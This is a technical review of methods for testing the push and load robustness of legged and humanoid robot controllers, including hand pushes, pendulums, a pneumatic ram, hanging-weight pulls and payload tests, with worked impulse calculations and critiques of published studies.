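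A rough estimate suggests that the ball was the mildest of these tests. Suppose it weighed 1 kg and flew at 5 m/s. It would deliver 5 N·s if it dropped straight down after the hit and up to 10 N·s if it bounced back, which would change Digit's speed by 0.1 to 0.2 m/s. The 35 kg example robot can absorb a change of 0.37 m/s without taking a step. Radosavovic and colleagues acknowledge that pulling very hard on a cable attached to the robot can make it fall, but they don't say how hard. They also found that their controller moved sideways better to the left than to the right, so testing pushes from only one side could give misleading results.

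By 2024 the demonstrations had become rougher but no more precise. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports recovery from "heavy external forces" and refers the reader to a figure. *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (Long, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows robots resisting disturbances on four legs and on two. In videos on the project page, an adult kicks a robot as it climbs and descends stairs, drags it by the leg, and pulls it down from a high platform. The captions describe the situations but give no forces.

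### Humanoids in 2026

Papers still vary in how much they report about pushes. Of five humanoid papers from 2026, two describe pushes on hardware without any numbers, one gives recovery times without the size of the pushes, and two give the forces.

In *ADAPT*, Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 controller that receives an estimate of outside forces, which the robot computes from its motion and motor torques. In simulation, they applied forces of up to 60 N, 50% above the training maximum, and measured speed errors and drift. On the real robot, an operator pulled at the torso and shoulder while the robot stood. Snapshots show it resisting more strongly than with a baseline controller that lacks the estimate, but they come with no force measurements, number of pulls or success rate. Lee and colleagues tested *ADP* thoroughly in simulation, but they describe their hand pushes on the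 real G1 as qualitative.

*FORGE* (2026) reports hardware tests with a 30 N push at the wrist and a 50 cm drag of the body, and shows representative traces in which the robot recovers. It does not give the duration of the push, so the impulse could be 3 N·s (over 0.1 s) or 30 N·s (over 1 s).

*Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (2026) uses unmeasured pushes to compare two planners on a humanoid that can brace itself with a hand against nearby surfaces. The new planner uses learned models of stability to plan the contact. The testers alternated between it and a baseline planner from push to push, so a tester who gradually grew tired or bolder would affect both about equally. To check that the pushes were similar, they compared the slope of the capture-point error at the time of the push, which differed by less than 5% on average between the two planners.

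In the pendulum equations, the slope before the robot reacts depends on a push's force but not its duration, so the impulses may have differed by more.

With a wall in front of the robot and a tilted surface beside it, the new planner cut the average recovery time by 57% over ten pushes. If the ten were split evenly, each average comes from five pushes. In another round, the robot reached high stability in 316 ms when it braced with a hand and in 384 ms when it did not, an 18% reduction. This comparison is weaker because the pushes without bracing were those that failed to trigger the bracing planner. They may have differed in strength or direction, so the reduction can't be credited to bracing alone.

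### What an unmeasured push can show

A hand push takes seconds and needs no equipment. Testers can also try situations that would be awkward to set up with a machine, such as a kick halfway up a staircase. Hand pushes are good at exposing gross faults, because a robot that falls after a light shove has a problem even if nobody measured the force. Surviving an unmeasured push shows much less. Weng and colleagues found that a harder blow doesn't always have a worse outcome, so a robot that survives a violent shove on video won't necessarily survive gentler ones.

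Weng and colleagues want a test to be adaptive (it works on many kinds of robot), repeatable (nearly the same settings produce nearly the same blow), and fair (the robot under test doesn't alter the blow). Pushing by hand is adaptive, but it does badly on repeatability and fairness.

Pushing by hand can be unfair to a controller that resists, because the same force delivers more impulse when the robot moves away more slowly. Suppose a tester pushes the 35 kg example robot with a steady 100 N until it has moved 10 cm, the limit of the tester's reach. If the robot gives way freely, the contact lasts 0.26 s and the impulse is 26 N·s. If its feet push back with 50 N, the contact lasts 0.37 s and the impulse is 37 N·s, about 40% more, though the shove feels the same to the tester. In a side-by-side video of two controllers, this can make the stiffer one look worse than it is.

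The effect of a push also depends on where it lands. An impulse applied 1.0 m above the floor gives the robot 43% more angular momentum about its feet than the same impulse at 0.7 m. A viewer can estimate the height of a push from a video, and perhaps its timing in the stride, but can only guess at the force.

After a few falls, the tester also learns which shoves the robot handles badly, and may avoid them to protect an expensive machine. Radosavovic and colleagues left out a hardware test on loose planks because they feared damage, and the same worry presumably leads many testers to push more gently. Someone who wants to make a rival controller look bad could use the same knowledge to shove the robot when it is more likely to fall.

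Published videos can also make a controller look more reliable than it is, because people naturally choose their best clip and leave out the other takes, even without meaning to mislead. A controller that survives 70% of pushes has a 17% chance of surviving five in a row. If the tester films ten such sequences, there is an 84% chance that at least one shows five straight recoveries.

Adjustments between attempts also make the reported results harder to interpret. Hwangbo and colleagues mention that they raised the success rate of their getting-up test to 100% by relaxing limits on joint speed, and that the published results come from the second day of hardware experiments. Leaving the earlier failures out of the nine reported attempts is reasonable because the settings were different, but including them separately would have helped readers judge how sensitive the controller was to those settings.

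### Sticks and load cells

A force sensor can measure how hard a person pushes a robot. The most extensive example is a set of more than 300 pushes on Bolt, a small biped with point feet and no arms. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025) pushed the base of the real robot with an instrumented stick. They recorded the stick's position and angle to get the direction of the push, and recorded the force on the robot to compute the impulse. In each direction, they increased the force until the robot fell and recorded the largest impulse it had withstood.

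Roux and colleagues plot these limits as a percentage of body weight multiplied by seconds. Bolt did best against pushes to its back or sides. It was weaker against pushes to the front and the corners, except in the upper right corner of the plot. They attribute this odd result to too few pushes.

Their explanation depends on how they calculated the score. If the score is the largest impulse the robot survived in that sector, too few pushes should make the robot look weaker, because another push can raise the score but never lower it. If the score averages the limits from several series, too few pushes could make it too high or too low. Three hundred pushes over eight sectors is about 38 each, so if a series took ten pushes to reach a fall, each sector would have only about four limits. Bolt also trailed a cable to an external computer and power supply. The cable might have steadied the robot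 against pushes from one side, though Roux and colleagues don't suggest this.

The paper compares an impulse of 4% of body weight for one second to a 2.8 kg ball striking a 70 kg person over one second. This is a little misleading, because the impulse equals that of the ball resting its weight on the person for a second. A ball that hit the person and then dropped straight down would have to arrive at 9.8 m/s to deliver the same impulse. The example is also milder than some training disturbances, which changed the base's velocity by up to 0.5 m/s along each horizontal axis, equivalent to about 5% of body weight for one second.

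In *Hold Before You Step*, testers pushed a humanoid by hand through a load cell, an electronic force sensor. For precise timing, the load cell took 7,500 readings a second and shared a clock with the robot. One set of tests had 71 pushes of 16 to 45 N from four directions over two sessions. The testers wanted to find out how quickly a robot without force sensors can detect a push from its joints and motion sensor. Because hand pushes vary, they timed each signal from the moment it reached half of its own plateau.

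The controller switched to its position-holding mode a median of 69 ms after the force passed 25 N, and the middle half of the delays ran from 59 to 144 ms. The median delay is about two frames of video at 30 frames a second. If the 35 kg example robot took 69 ms to react to a sudden push, the largest impulse it could withstand without stepping would drop from 13 to about 10 N·s.

The testers also guarded against selective reporting. After a pilot session, they registered their measures, statistical tests and rules for excluding pushes. Those rules could use only load cell readings and foot contact with the ground, so nobody could discard a push because the robot had responded badly.

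It may seem simpler to let the robot estimate the push itself, as ADAPT does. For a steady force that lasts T seconds, ADAPT's basic estimator reaches a fraction

1 − e^(−3T)

of the true value. That is 26% after 0.1 s and 78% after 0.5 s, and a smoothing filter then delays the signal further. The estimate also mixes the push with foot impacts, joint friction and errors in the robot model. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the delay for sudden pushes. This kind of signal may help a controller lean against a steady pull, but it can't replace a load cell in a test of short shoves.

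If a load cell measures each push, the irregularity of hand pushes matters much less. The tester doesn't need to repeat a 20 N·s push exactly, because pushes of 18, 21 and 25 N·s all supply points for the logistic curve that relates impulse to survival. A load cell in a rope can do the same for pulls, as long as the tester also records the rope's direction and any moments when it goes slack. The tester still chooses when and where to push. Drawing the directions and sizes at random beforehand would remove much of that choice, although the tester would match the planned sizes only roughly.

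## Measured impacts and pulls on real robots

A load cell measures a hand push but does not control it, so some effects are too small to detect with hand pushes. According to the pendulum model in *Hold Before You Step*, every 10 ms of delay in detecting a push reduces the largest push a G1 can take without stepping by about 3.7%. On the real robot, the median for the largest sideways push was 69 N, so 10 ms would change it by less than 3 N. Hand pushes varied too much to reveal such a difference, so the testers stopped the delay experiment and recommend repeating it with a machine that delivers the same push every time.

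They found a larger effect when they pushed the robot by hand. With stepping disabled, they tested their controller, which is not learned, with and without its position-holding mode, using 12 series of pushes for each. The testers aimed to raise the push from 30 N to 80 N within a series and stopped at the first failure. The score for each series was the largest push the robot withstood, and the median score was 69 N with the mode and 0 N without it. The better controller faced more of the hard pushes, but this doesn't bias the comparison because each series counts as one observation.

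Machines that can repeat a push fairly precisely have existed for several years, some striking the robot and others pulling on it. On the humanoid Digit, the published impulses, in newton-seconds, for a striking machine and a pulling machine differ almost fourfold, and mechanics accounts for much of the difference.

### Swinging pendulums

Gravity sets the speed of a pendulum, so a tester can repeat a blow by releasing it from the same height. If a mass M hangs on a light bar of length L and swings down from an angle θ, it reaches the bottom with energy E, speed v and momentum p:

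E = MgL(1 − cos θ), v = √(2gL(1 − cos θ)), p = Mv

A pendulum with a 10 kg mass on a 1 m bar, released at 30° from vertical, reaches the bottom of its swing at 1.6 m/s, with 13 J of kinetic energy and 16 N·s of momentum. Materials engineers also use a pendulum in the Charpy test, which dates from 1896 and measures how much energy a sample absorbs as it breaks.

In *Dysturbance* (2020), Monteleone, Negrello and colleagues used an unpowered pendulum to strike Alter-Ego, a robot with a humanoid upper body that balances on two wheels. A sensor at the pivot measured the pendulum's angle, and a force sensor on the striking head took 10,000 readings a second. The robot never fell at forces below about 500 N. It fell in at most 40% of impacts between 500 and 700 N, and in at least 40% of stronger impacts.

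Peak force is a poor way to label these zones because the impulse also depends on how long the contact lasts. If the force rises and falls like half a sine wave with a peak of 500 N, the impulse is about 3 N·s for a 10 ms contact and 16 N·s for a 50 ms contact. The group ran into this problem when it built a powered version of the machine, described in *A method to benchmark the balance resilience of robots* (2023). It had planned to define each impact by its energy and peak force, assuming that contact always lasts equally long. Trials on a dummy showed that the contact time changed with the energy, so the group switched to energy and impulse. A tester can set these two separately by changing the pendulum's mass and speed. A 5 kg pendulum at 2 m/s and a 20 kg pendulum at 0.5 m/s both carry 10 N·s, but the first has 10 J of energy and the second 2.5 J.

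The powered machine, also called DYSTURBANCE, can strike a robot or press on it slowly. For a strike, a motor lifts the pendulum, then a clutch disconnects the two so that the pendulum falls freely and the shock can't reach the motor. A brake stops the swing afterwards. For slow tests, the clutch stays engaged and the motor pushes the tip of the pendulum against the robot. The force sensor on the tip measures sharp peaks well but drifts under a steady load, so in slow tests the group calculates the force from the torque on the shaft, after subtracting the effect of the pendulum's weight. All measurements come from the machine's own sensors, which makes robots with different sensors easier to compare.

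The group could calculate the impulse of a blow from these measurements by adding up the force over the contact time or by taking the change in the pendulum's momentum. The second method proved more reliable because it was hard to tell exactly when contact began and ended. On the dummy, the measured impulse averaged 59% of the value predicted for a pendulum that stops on impact. If the whole shortfall came from the pendulum continuing forward, the pendulum kept about 41% of its speed. A rebound increases the impulse instead. In the 2020 tests, Alter-Ego returned about 10% of the energy when it stayed upright, so the pendulum bounced back at roughly a third of its incoming speed and the robot received about a third more momentum than the pendulum had brought.

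The 2023 campaign had 1,120 runs, ten in each condition, and took about four days. All the blows and pushes hit the front of the robot's chest, 80 cm above the floor. The group left out tests from the side because Alter-Ego's wheels can't roll sideways, and hard enough blows would have broken it. Within an impact condition, the impulse typically varied by only about 0.37 N·s. The controller was a linear quadratic regulator, which multiplies the robot's tilt, position and speeds by fixed gains that an engineer calculates from a model. It was not learned, so the campaign demonstrates the machine but provides no direct evidence about learned controllers.

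In the slow tests, the machine raised its force by 1 N per second or moved its tip forward by 1.5 cm per second. Alter-Ego never fell, because its gains favoured staying upright over staying in place, and it rolled away. The group stopped each test when the pendulum reached its permitted travel of 40 cm, so they could not report a limit. A learned walking controller could create the same scoring problem by stepping backwards whenever someone leaned on the robot.

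The effect of repeated pushes depended on whether the machine held the size of the movement or the size of the force constant. When it moved its tip back and forth by a set distance, fast movements were more dangerous than long ones. When it applied an oscillating force of a set size, the robot withstood fast oscillations better, and a band of low frequencies caused the most trouble. Moving a body through the same distance at a higher frequency takes a larger force, whereas a force of fixed size has less time to move the body before it reverses. On a free 35 kg body, a 10 N oscillation produces a swing of about 3 cm either way at 0.5 Hz but less than 2 mm at 2 Hz. A report that a robot withstands shaking at 2 Hz therefore has to give the size of the force or of the movement.

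To compare robots of different sizes, the group scales its results against an average person, using the force and energy needed to tip over a rigid block with the same mass, height and base. For the 35 kg example robot, the tipping energy is about 2.4 J. The robot gains the same kinetic energy from a push of 13 N·s, the largest it can withstand without stepping, so the block and the inverted pendulum give the same result here.

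Pendulum tests of learned humanoid controllers exist but are less precise. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) describes a test in which a ball hung from the ceiling was released by hand and swung into a robot running a learned controller. The robot held its position when hit by a 2 kg ball, stepped back when hit by a 4 kg ball, and stayed upright with balls of up to 5 kg. But the ball's momentum at impact also depends on how far it drops. A 5 kg ball has a momentum of 7 N·s after dropping 10 cm and 16 N·s after dropping 50 cm.

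*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses data from a more recent test, in which a pendulum struck a four-legged Unitree Go2 running its manufacturer's controller, under a draft ASTM test method. The paper scores how far each blow had displaced and turned the robot once it settled, rather than counting falls. This score is informative even when the robot never falls, but its average still has to be estimated from few trials.

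Their method resembles the running measure of evidence that Snyder and colleagues use to compare two policies. It bets against every possible value μ of the average, with scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1. After a trial with score y, it multiplies the winnings against μ by

1 + λ(y − μ)

and it rules out μ once the winnings reach 20 times the initial stake. The values that survive form a 95% confidence interval. Simulations help to choose λ, the size and direction of the bet, before each trial. Suppose every blow gives a score of 0.1. A bold bet of λ = −1.5 rules out an average of 0.5 after 7 trials, while a timid bet of λ = −0.5 needs 17. A bad simulator leads to bad bets and a wider interval, but it doesn't make the interval invalid. Across their experiments, Chen and Weng obtained intervals about half as wide as those from existing methods, and about a third narrower with 30 trials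 or fewer. They had no matching simulator for the Go2 data, so they guided the bets with a bank of artificial score distributions.

### The pneumatic ram

Weng and colleagues argue that pendulums are too limited for testing large or moving robots, because gravity and the frame restrict the speed and direction of the blow. They used a ram instead, which drives a 6.4 kg impactor in a straight line with compressed air. Other researchers had already used the same machine to strike crash-test dummies and hockey helmets. The impactor's top speed rises in proportion to the air pressure. Between 1.5 and 4.4 m/s, it stayed within 0.1 m/s of the fitted line, which corresponds to a momentum error of at most 0.64 N·s.

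Digit walked in place in front of the ram, which struck it from the front at a height of 99.2 cm. The tests covered three controllers:

- TM, a hand-designed controller, chooses footsteps with simple rules and calculates the joint torques from a model of the robot.
- TL is partly learned. A network trained by reinforcement learning decides how the body and feet should move, and a conventional controller of the same type as TM's turns this into torques.
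- AR is an earlier version of the manufacturer's own controller, whose workings are not public.

AR stops stepping when the commanded speed is zero, so the operator had to keep it walking in place by repeatedly sending speed commands of up to 0.1 m/s. The other two controllers did not need these commands. AR's results therefore depend slightly on the operator's timing.

A 5.4 cm block of foam protected the robot's chest, where one of its cameras sits near the point of impact, and a second block covered the face of the ram. A loose tether to a sliding overhead rail caught the robot when it lost its balance. This equipment was the same for all three controllers, so it doesn't obviously favour any of them. But foam spreads the blow over a longer time, so an unpadded robot might do worse at the same speed.

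The testers started at about 50 psi (3.4 bar) and raised the pressure to at most 95 psi. They stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row, so TL, the partly learned one, received 9 blows, compared with 13 for TM and 14 for AR.

The best controller was TM, which withstood a momentum of 26.4 N·s. Weng and colleagues compare this with the average of 26.5 N·s reported for straight punches by Olympic boxers, but note that the contact materials differ. AR recovered from a harder blow, at 4.23 m/s, which works out to 27.1 N·s, so the ranking must depend on how often each controller fell across its whole series. With only 9 to 14 blows per controller, only very large differences would be reliable.

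The ram tests also give a good reason not to report force. The ram slowed down faster against AR than against TM, especially at high speed. Stopping a ram with 26 N·s of momentum in 30 ms takes an average force of almost 900 N, while stopping it in 50 ms takes just over 500 N. Measured in newtons, these would count as different tests, although the tester did exactly the same thing in both. Weng and colleagues conclude that the fair measure is the ram's momentum just before contact, since the robot can't alter it.

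That makes it a good label for the test but not quite a measure of what the robot received. For two free bodies of masses m and M, the impulse is

J = (1 + e)·mM/(m + M)·v

where e is the speed at which they separate divided by the speed at which they met. With the ram at 4.12 m/s and a 45 kg robot, J is 23 N·s if the two move on together (e = 0) and 46 N·s if they bounce apart perfectly (e = 1). The ram sometimes did bounce back. A controller that holds the body stiffly may cause a stronger rebound and so receive a larger push for the same reported momentum. It would be best to publish the momentum before contact as the setting and the momentum the ram lost as the result. The testers recorded the ram's speed before and after each impact, so the second figure would need little extra work.

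### Why a harder blow can have a better outcome

AR fell after a blow at 3.89 m/s but recovered from one at 4.23 m/s. TL recovered from a blow at 3.214 m/s but fell after one at 3.216 m/s. Weng and colleagues cite both pairs together, but the pairs are not equally informative.

TL's two blows differed by only 0.013 N·s, about a fiftieth of the ram's 0.64 N·s error, so practically the same impact led to different outcomes. AR's two blows differed by 2.2 N·s, much more than the ram's error. A third blow, at 4.26 m/s, made AR fall again.

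The timing of the blow within the stride could easily explain a reversal of this size. For a 45 kg robot with ω = 3.3 per second and a 40 cm step, the stepping formula gives a limit 3.4 N·s higher if the foot lands after 0.30 s instead of 0.35 s. The body's movement before the blow also matters. If Digit is swaying towards the ram at 5 cm/s, it has over 2 N·s of momentum opposing the blow. The testers considered the robot's sway and drift minor but could not say how they affected the outcome.

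In *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* (2024), the size of a simulated impact on Rabbit, a flat two-legged robot model, likewise had no simple relation to whether the robot fell. According to the paper, repeating the same test on two nearly equal controllers can also change which one ranks higher. The recovery rate could still follow an S-shaped curve, because a harder blow can make a fall more likely on average even if, in many pairs of blows, only the weaker one causes a fall. But a tester who finds one fall at 3.89 m/s can't assume that every harder blow will also cause one.

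### A timed hanging weight

A ram of this kind is rare outside crash laboratories. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) describes a cheaper test, with a parts list and building instructions. A rope runs from the robot, at a height of 122 cm, to a weight held up by magnets. When the magnets release the weight, it pulls on the robot for a set time, until a microcontroller disconnects it and leaves the robot free to recover. The amount of weight determines the force of the pull.

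The robot was again a Digit, but this time it stood still. It was pulled from the front, the back and both sides with forces of 79 to 214 N for 200 to 500 ms, giving impulses of 16 to 107 N·s. A trial counted as a success if the robot did not fall, even if it took a step. Each combination had up to five trials, which stopped at the first fall to protect the robot.

The tests initially included three controllers, the manufacturer's and two fully learned ones that differed in their rewards. The Clock Based controller was rewarded for lifting and placing its feet in time with a clock. The Single Contact controller was rewarded for having just one foot on the ground while walking, but its reward did not depend on foot contact while standing. Van Marum and colleagues chose this standing reward because rewarding the robot for keeping both feet down would penalize the steps that prevent a fall.

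Success depended on direction as well as on force and duration:

| Controller | Forward and backward pulls | Sideways pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Clock Based | Worse than Single Contact in both directions | Success varied with force and duration |
| Single Contact | Better than Clock Based, but failed completely at the strongest, longest backward pull | Large left–right differences, with some failures at weaker pulls than it survived |
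| Manufacturer's | Worse overall than the retrained Single Contact controller | Worse overall than the retrained Single Contact controller |
| Single Contact, retrained | No falls, including at 258 N for 500 ms | No falls, including at 258 N for 500 ms |

The Single Contact controller's results for sideways impulses differed considerably between left and right, and in some cases the robot survived a larger impulse more easily than a smaller one.

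The moment in the stride can't explain this, because the robot was standing. Training also included a term that encouraged mirror-image behaviour on the two sides. Small hardware asymmetries or chance may have contributed. If the true success rate is 80% at one impulse and 70% at a larger one, the robot will fall at least once in five trials at the smaller impulse and pass all five at the larger one about 11% of the time. A chart with many combinations is therefore likely to contain a few such reversals. Stopping at the first fall also lowers the scores, because later successes can't be counted. A controller that survives 80% of pulls would average only about 64%.

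The failures led van Marum and colleagues to look at the pushes they had used in training. At every 20 ms time step, the simulated robot had a 1% chance of a push, or about one push every two seconds. Each push had a force of 200 to 800 N but lasted a single time step, so its impulse was only 4 to 16 N·s. The pulls on the real robot started at 16 N·s. Informal tests had earlier suggested that more varied pushes made no difference.

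The researchers retrained the Single Contact controller with the same reward and with pushes of 20 to 200 N lasting 200 to 500 ms (impulses of 4 to 100 N·s). The new controller passed every pull in the benchmark. It also withstood the most the device could deliver, 258 N for 500 ms (nominally 129 N·s), in all four directions. Its limit is unknown because the researchers did not want to risk the robot further.

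This hardware test exposed a fault and led to a repair. Longer training pushes are the most plausible reason for the improvement, though the retraining also left more time between command changes. The new training pushes cover nearly the same range as the test, so a perfect score was easier to achieve on the original pulls than on an unfamiliar disturbance. The 258 N pulls are stronger evidence because they exceed the 200 N training limit.

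Robustness may also require more energy. Before the retraining, both learned controllers used more energy per metre of walking than the manufacturer's controller, and they stamped their feet audibly. Van Marum and colleagues suggest that the controllers may step hard so that the robot is always ready for a disturbance. They could not measure the retrained controller's energy use because an experiment damaged the robot.

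The device has a mechanical weakness, too. A hanging weight pulls with its full weight only while it stays still or falls at a constant speed. When the robot gives way, the weight accelerates downwards and the rope tension drops. If the weight has mass m and is falling at speed v when the timer disconnects it, the impulse on the robot is

J = mgT − mv

A 200 N weight has a mass of 20.4 kg. Over 0.5 s it delivers 100 N·s to a robot that doesn't move, but only 69 N·s to a free 45 kg body. A robot that resists therefore receives a larger impulse than one that yields, as with a hand push of limited reach. The impulse on Digit should lie between these two values, and a load cell in the rope would measure it.

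A variant of the device gives the robot a jerk instead of a steady pull. *Adapting Gait Frequency for Posture-regulating Humanoid Push-recovery via Hierarchical Model Predictive Control* (2024) uses it to test a humanoid whose controller plans movements by optimisation and was not learned. A weight falls freely before it tightens a rope around the robot's waist, and it stops pulling when it reaches the floor. A high-speed camera timed the pull at about 0.1 s. Because the weight is already moving when the rope tightens, it also transfers some of its momentum to the robot. For a 5 kg weight that has fallen 30 cm, a free 35 kg body would receive almost 11 N·s from the jerk and at most another 5 N·s from the weight's continued pull over 0.1 s. The test is therefore closer to a blow than to the steady pull of the timed weight.

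### Comparing the blow with the pull

Van Marum and colleagues show Digit withstanding 0.5 s pulls of 150 N sideways and 200 N along its walking direction, which are nominal impulses of 75 and 100 N·s. The best result with the ram, on the same type of robot, was 26.4 N·s, but the difference does not show that the learned controller is almost four times as robust.

| | Ram | Hanging weight |
|---|---|---|
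| Robot's task | Walking in place | Standing |
| Direction | From the front | Front, back and both sides |
| Height of contact | 99 cm | 122 cm |
| Duration | Roughly 0.05 s | 0.2 to 0.5 s |
| Impulse withstood | 26.4 N·s | 100 N·s (200 N for 0.5 s) |
| Equivalent sudden blow | About 25 N·s | About 49 N·s |

The last row corrects for duration with a formula from *Hold Before You Step* that works for a force of any shape. The formula multiplies the force at time t after the start by e^(−ωt) before adding it up:

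J_eq = ∫ e^(−ωt)·F(t) dt

Digit's ω is near 3.3 per second if its centre of mass is about 90 cm high. A steady pull lasting 0.5 s then displaces the capture point about half as much as a sudden blow of the same impulse, so a 100 N·s pull is equivalent to a 49 N·s blow. Because the pendulum equation is linear, this ratio is the same wherever the robot steps, as long as it makes the same movements in both cases. This correction alone reduces the gap from almost fourfold to about twofold.

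The rope pulled 23 cm higher than the ram struck, which widens the gap again by giving each newton-second 23% more leverage about the feet. Two unknowns, the ram's rebound and the rope's tension, could narrow the gap. If the ram bounced off Digit at a third of its incoming speed, as the pendulum bounced off Alter-Ego, the robot received about 35 N·s instead of 26. If Digit yielded freely to the rope, the pull delivered 69 N·s instead of 100. Depending on these unknowns, the pull was between 1.3 and 2.4 times as hard to withstand as the blow.

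Stance could account for some of the remaining difference. A standing robot starts at rest with both feet on the floor, whereas a robot walking in place often has only one foot down and may be swaying when it is pushed or pulled. Having the second foot down helps most against a sideways pull. Against a push from the front, the bigger problem for the walking robot is that it may not be able to put a raised foot down in time. Walking can also help if the raised foot is already moving to the right place.

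The controllers also differed. A hand-designed controller achieved the ram result, while the controller that passed all the pulls had been trained on pushes of almost the same size and length. TL was the only learning-based controller tested with the ram. It relied on a conventional controller for part of the work and was hit nine times. The manufacturer's controller was tested in both studies, but it walked in place in one and stood in the other, and the versions may have differed. The two studies therefore can't show whether learned controllers are more robust than hand-designed ones.

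The devices also test different abilities. At 50 target updates a second, a learned controller has time for two or three updates while the ram is in contact and about 25 during a half-second pull. It therefore has to recover from a blow after contact has ended, but it can adjust and even finish a step during a pull, before having to cope with the sudden release. The ram is more like a person walking into the robot, and the hanging weight is more like someone leaning on it or tugging at its arm.

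A laboratory would need to test one controller with both machines, in the same stance and at the same height, to separate the controller's effect from the device's. Matching the 200 N pull would take an impulse of about 49 N·s, which the 6.4 kg ram would deliver at 7.7 m/s. The ram can reach about 10 m/s, but the average force on the robot's chest would be almost 1,000 N over a 0.05 s contact.

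## Added mass and shifting loads on walking robots

The ram and the hanging weight push the robot for at most half a second, but a sandbag on its back stays there for the whole trial. Load tests are much easier to repeat than push tests because testers can weigh the bag and reuse it. Unlike push tests, they measure how well a controller keeps a robot walking when the robot is heavier, and often less balanced, than it was in training.

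### Setting up a load test

Where a tester fixes an added mass can matter more than how heavy it is. Wang, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy via Decoupling Reaction Force Control*, put payloads on a four-legged Unitree Go2 walking at a commanded 0.3 m/s. They started at 2.5 kg and added 2.5 kg at a time until the robot fell within 10 s, with ten trials at each mass. With a controller trained without any variation in mass, the robot could still walk with 10 kg on the middle of its back, though with an uneven gait. When they moved the payload 7 cm to one side, the same controller failed every trial at 2.5 kg. The Go2 weighs about 15 kg, so the off-centre 2.5 kg load shifted the combined centre of mass by only 1 cm.

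The result also depends on the range of loads used in training, so a load test should report that range and the load as a share of the robot's own mass. Ten kilograms is less than a quarter of ANYmal's mass but more than four-fifths of the mass of the Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot.

Counting only falls misses drift, as it does in push tests, and in added-mass tests it also misses a sagging body. A second controller in the Go2 tests had trained with up to 3 kg of extra mass, and it completed all ten trials with 2.5 kg off centre without falling. But its sideways speed error was 0.16 m/s. If all of that was steady drift, the robot would have ended a 10 s trial 1.6 m to the side after walking 3 m forwards. The best controller combined a learned policy with a conventional one that recalculated the forces on the feet about 500 times a second. Its sideways speed error stayed at 0.03 m/s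 or less, even with 7.5 kg off centre.

Motor heat is harder to test because it takes time to build up. Heating grows with the square of torque, so a load that doubles the torque in the legs produces about four times the heat. A robot that passes a 10 s trial could still overheat after ten minutes. Wang and colleagues found that the torque their conventional controller supplied at the lower leg joints rose roughly in proportion to the load, but did not report motor temperatures.

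### The first hardware tests

In their 2020 study of ANYmal, Lee and colleagues attached a 10 kg load to the robot, 23% of its weight, although the controller's simulated training had never included a load. They drove the robot straight at a step for 10 s, ten times at each height, and counted a trial as a success if both the front and hind legs got over. The loaded robot could still cross steps of up to 13.4 cm, while an older model-based controller crossed none.

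Another test measured lasting error as the loaded robot walked across flat ground in eight directions. The learned controller's average heading error stayed within 10°, with or without the load. The older controller's error reached about 30° when the robot walked sideways. Even a 10° error, if uncorrected, puts the robot 1.7 m to the side after 10 m.

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) tested a much heavier load relative to the robot's size. The researchers put up to 12 kg on a 12 kg A1, whose controller had trained with 0 to 6 kg, and had it walk 3 m. Each controller got five trials per load, or only two if it failed badly, to spare the robot. They report that their adaptive controller carried 12 kg with a high success rate. Even if it succeeded in all five trials, a true failure rate of 45% would still be plausible.

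The manufacturer's controller handled more than its advertised 5 kg, but its performance began to decline at 8 kg. The body sagged, and under heavier loads the robot eventually fell. A third controller, the adaptive one with its adaptation switched off, rarely fell above 8 kg. It would have scored well on a test that counted only falls, even though it did not move forward.

This comparison probably exaggerates the value of adaptation, because the third controller had learned to rely on an input that the testers then stopped updating. A policy trained from the start without that input would be a fairer baseline. Kumar and colleagues tested one in simulation under changing loads, friction and motor strength. It succeeded in 62.4% of episodes, compared with 73.5% for the adaptive controller and 52.1% for the one with adaptation switched off. Using this baseline cuts the adaptive controller's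 advantage roughly in half. The researchers left this policy out of the hardware tests to avoid damaging the robot.

Dao, Green and colleagues (2022) studied loads that move in *Sim-to-Real Learning for Bipedal Locomotion Under Unsensed Dynamic Loads*. Their robot was Cassie, a biped without arms or a torso that weighs about 31 kg. One load was a loose 5 kg box on a tray, and another was a pole with a 5 kg weight swinging from each end. No sensor measured the loads. They trained a separate policy for each load in simulation. On the real robot, they raised the walking speed until the robot fell or would not go any faster.

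| Load on Cassie | Top speed in simulation | Top speed on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 m/s | 3.0 m/s |
| Loose box on a tray | 2.1 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Two swinging weights | 2.5 m/s | 0.8 m/s |

The real robot reached 77% of its simulated speed without a load, but only 32% with the swinging weights. Moving loads evidently widened the sim-to-real gap, and Dao and colleagues conclude that domain randomisation was not enough to close it. They also trained a single policy on all the loads. It completed 83% of simulated command sequences with the swinging weights but failed with them on the real robot, where a version that had first learned to walk without a load succeeded. Dao and colleagues don't say how many attempts each policy had, so chance may explain part of the difference.

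The policy specialised for the box learned to take narrower steps, which kept the tray steadier, while the one specialised for the swinging weights learned to take wider steps, probably to resist the weights' sideways pull.

### How a controller infers its load

A walking robot usually has no sensor that weighs its load, but its joints sag under the weight. If an A1 carrying 5 kg has two feet on the ground, each of those legs supports an extra 25 N. If that force acts 10 cm from the knee, the knee needs another 2.5 N·m. With the stiffness that Kumar and colleagues used, 55 N·m per radian, the knee settles about 2.5° further from its target. A bump in the floor could produce the same reading on one step, but a load affects every step.

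Their method, RMA (rapid motor adaptation), trains a network in two phases to recognise such patterns. In the first, the simulator provides 17 values describing the robot and the ground, including the added mass and its position, the strength of each motor and the friction. One network compresses these values into eight numbers, which the walking policy receives along with its usual inputs. Reinforcement learning trains this network and the policy together, so the eight numbers come to describe how the robot should change its walk.

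In the second phase, another network learns to estimate the same eight numbers without the 17 facts, using only the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The true values are available in simulation, so the network can be trained to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and those values. During this phase, the simulated robot walks using the network's own estimates, which are poor at first, so the training data includes stumbling as well as good walking.

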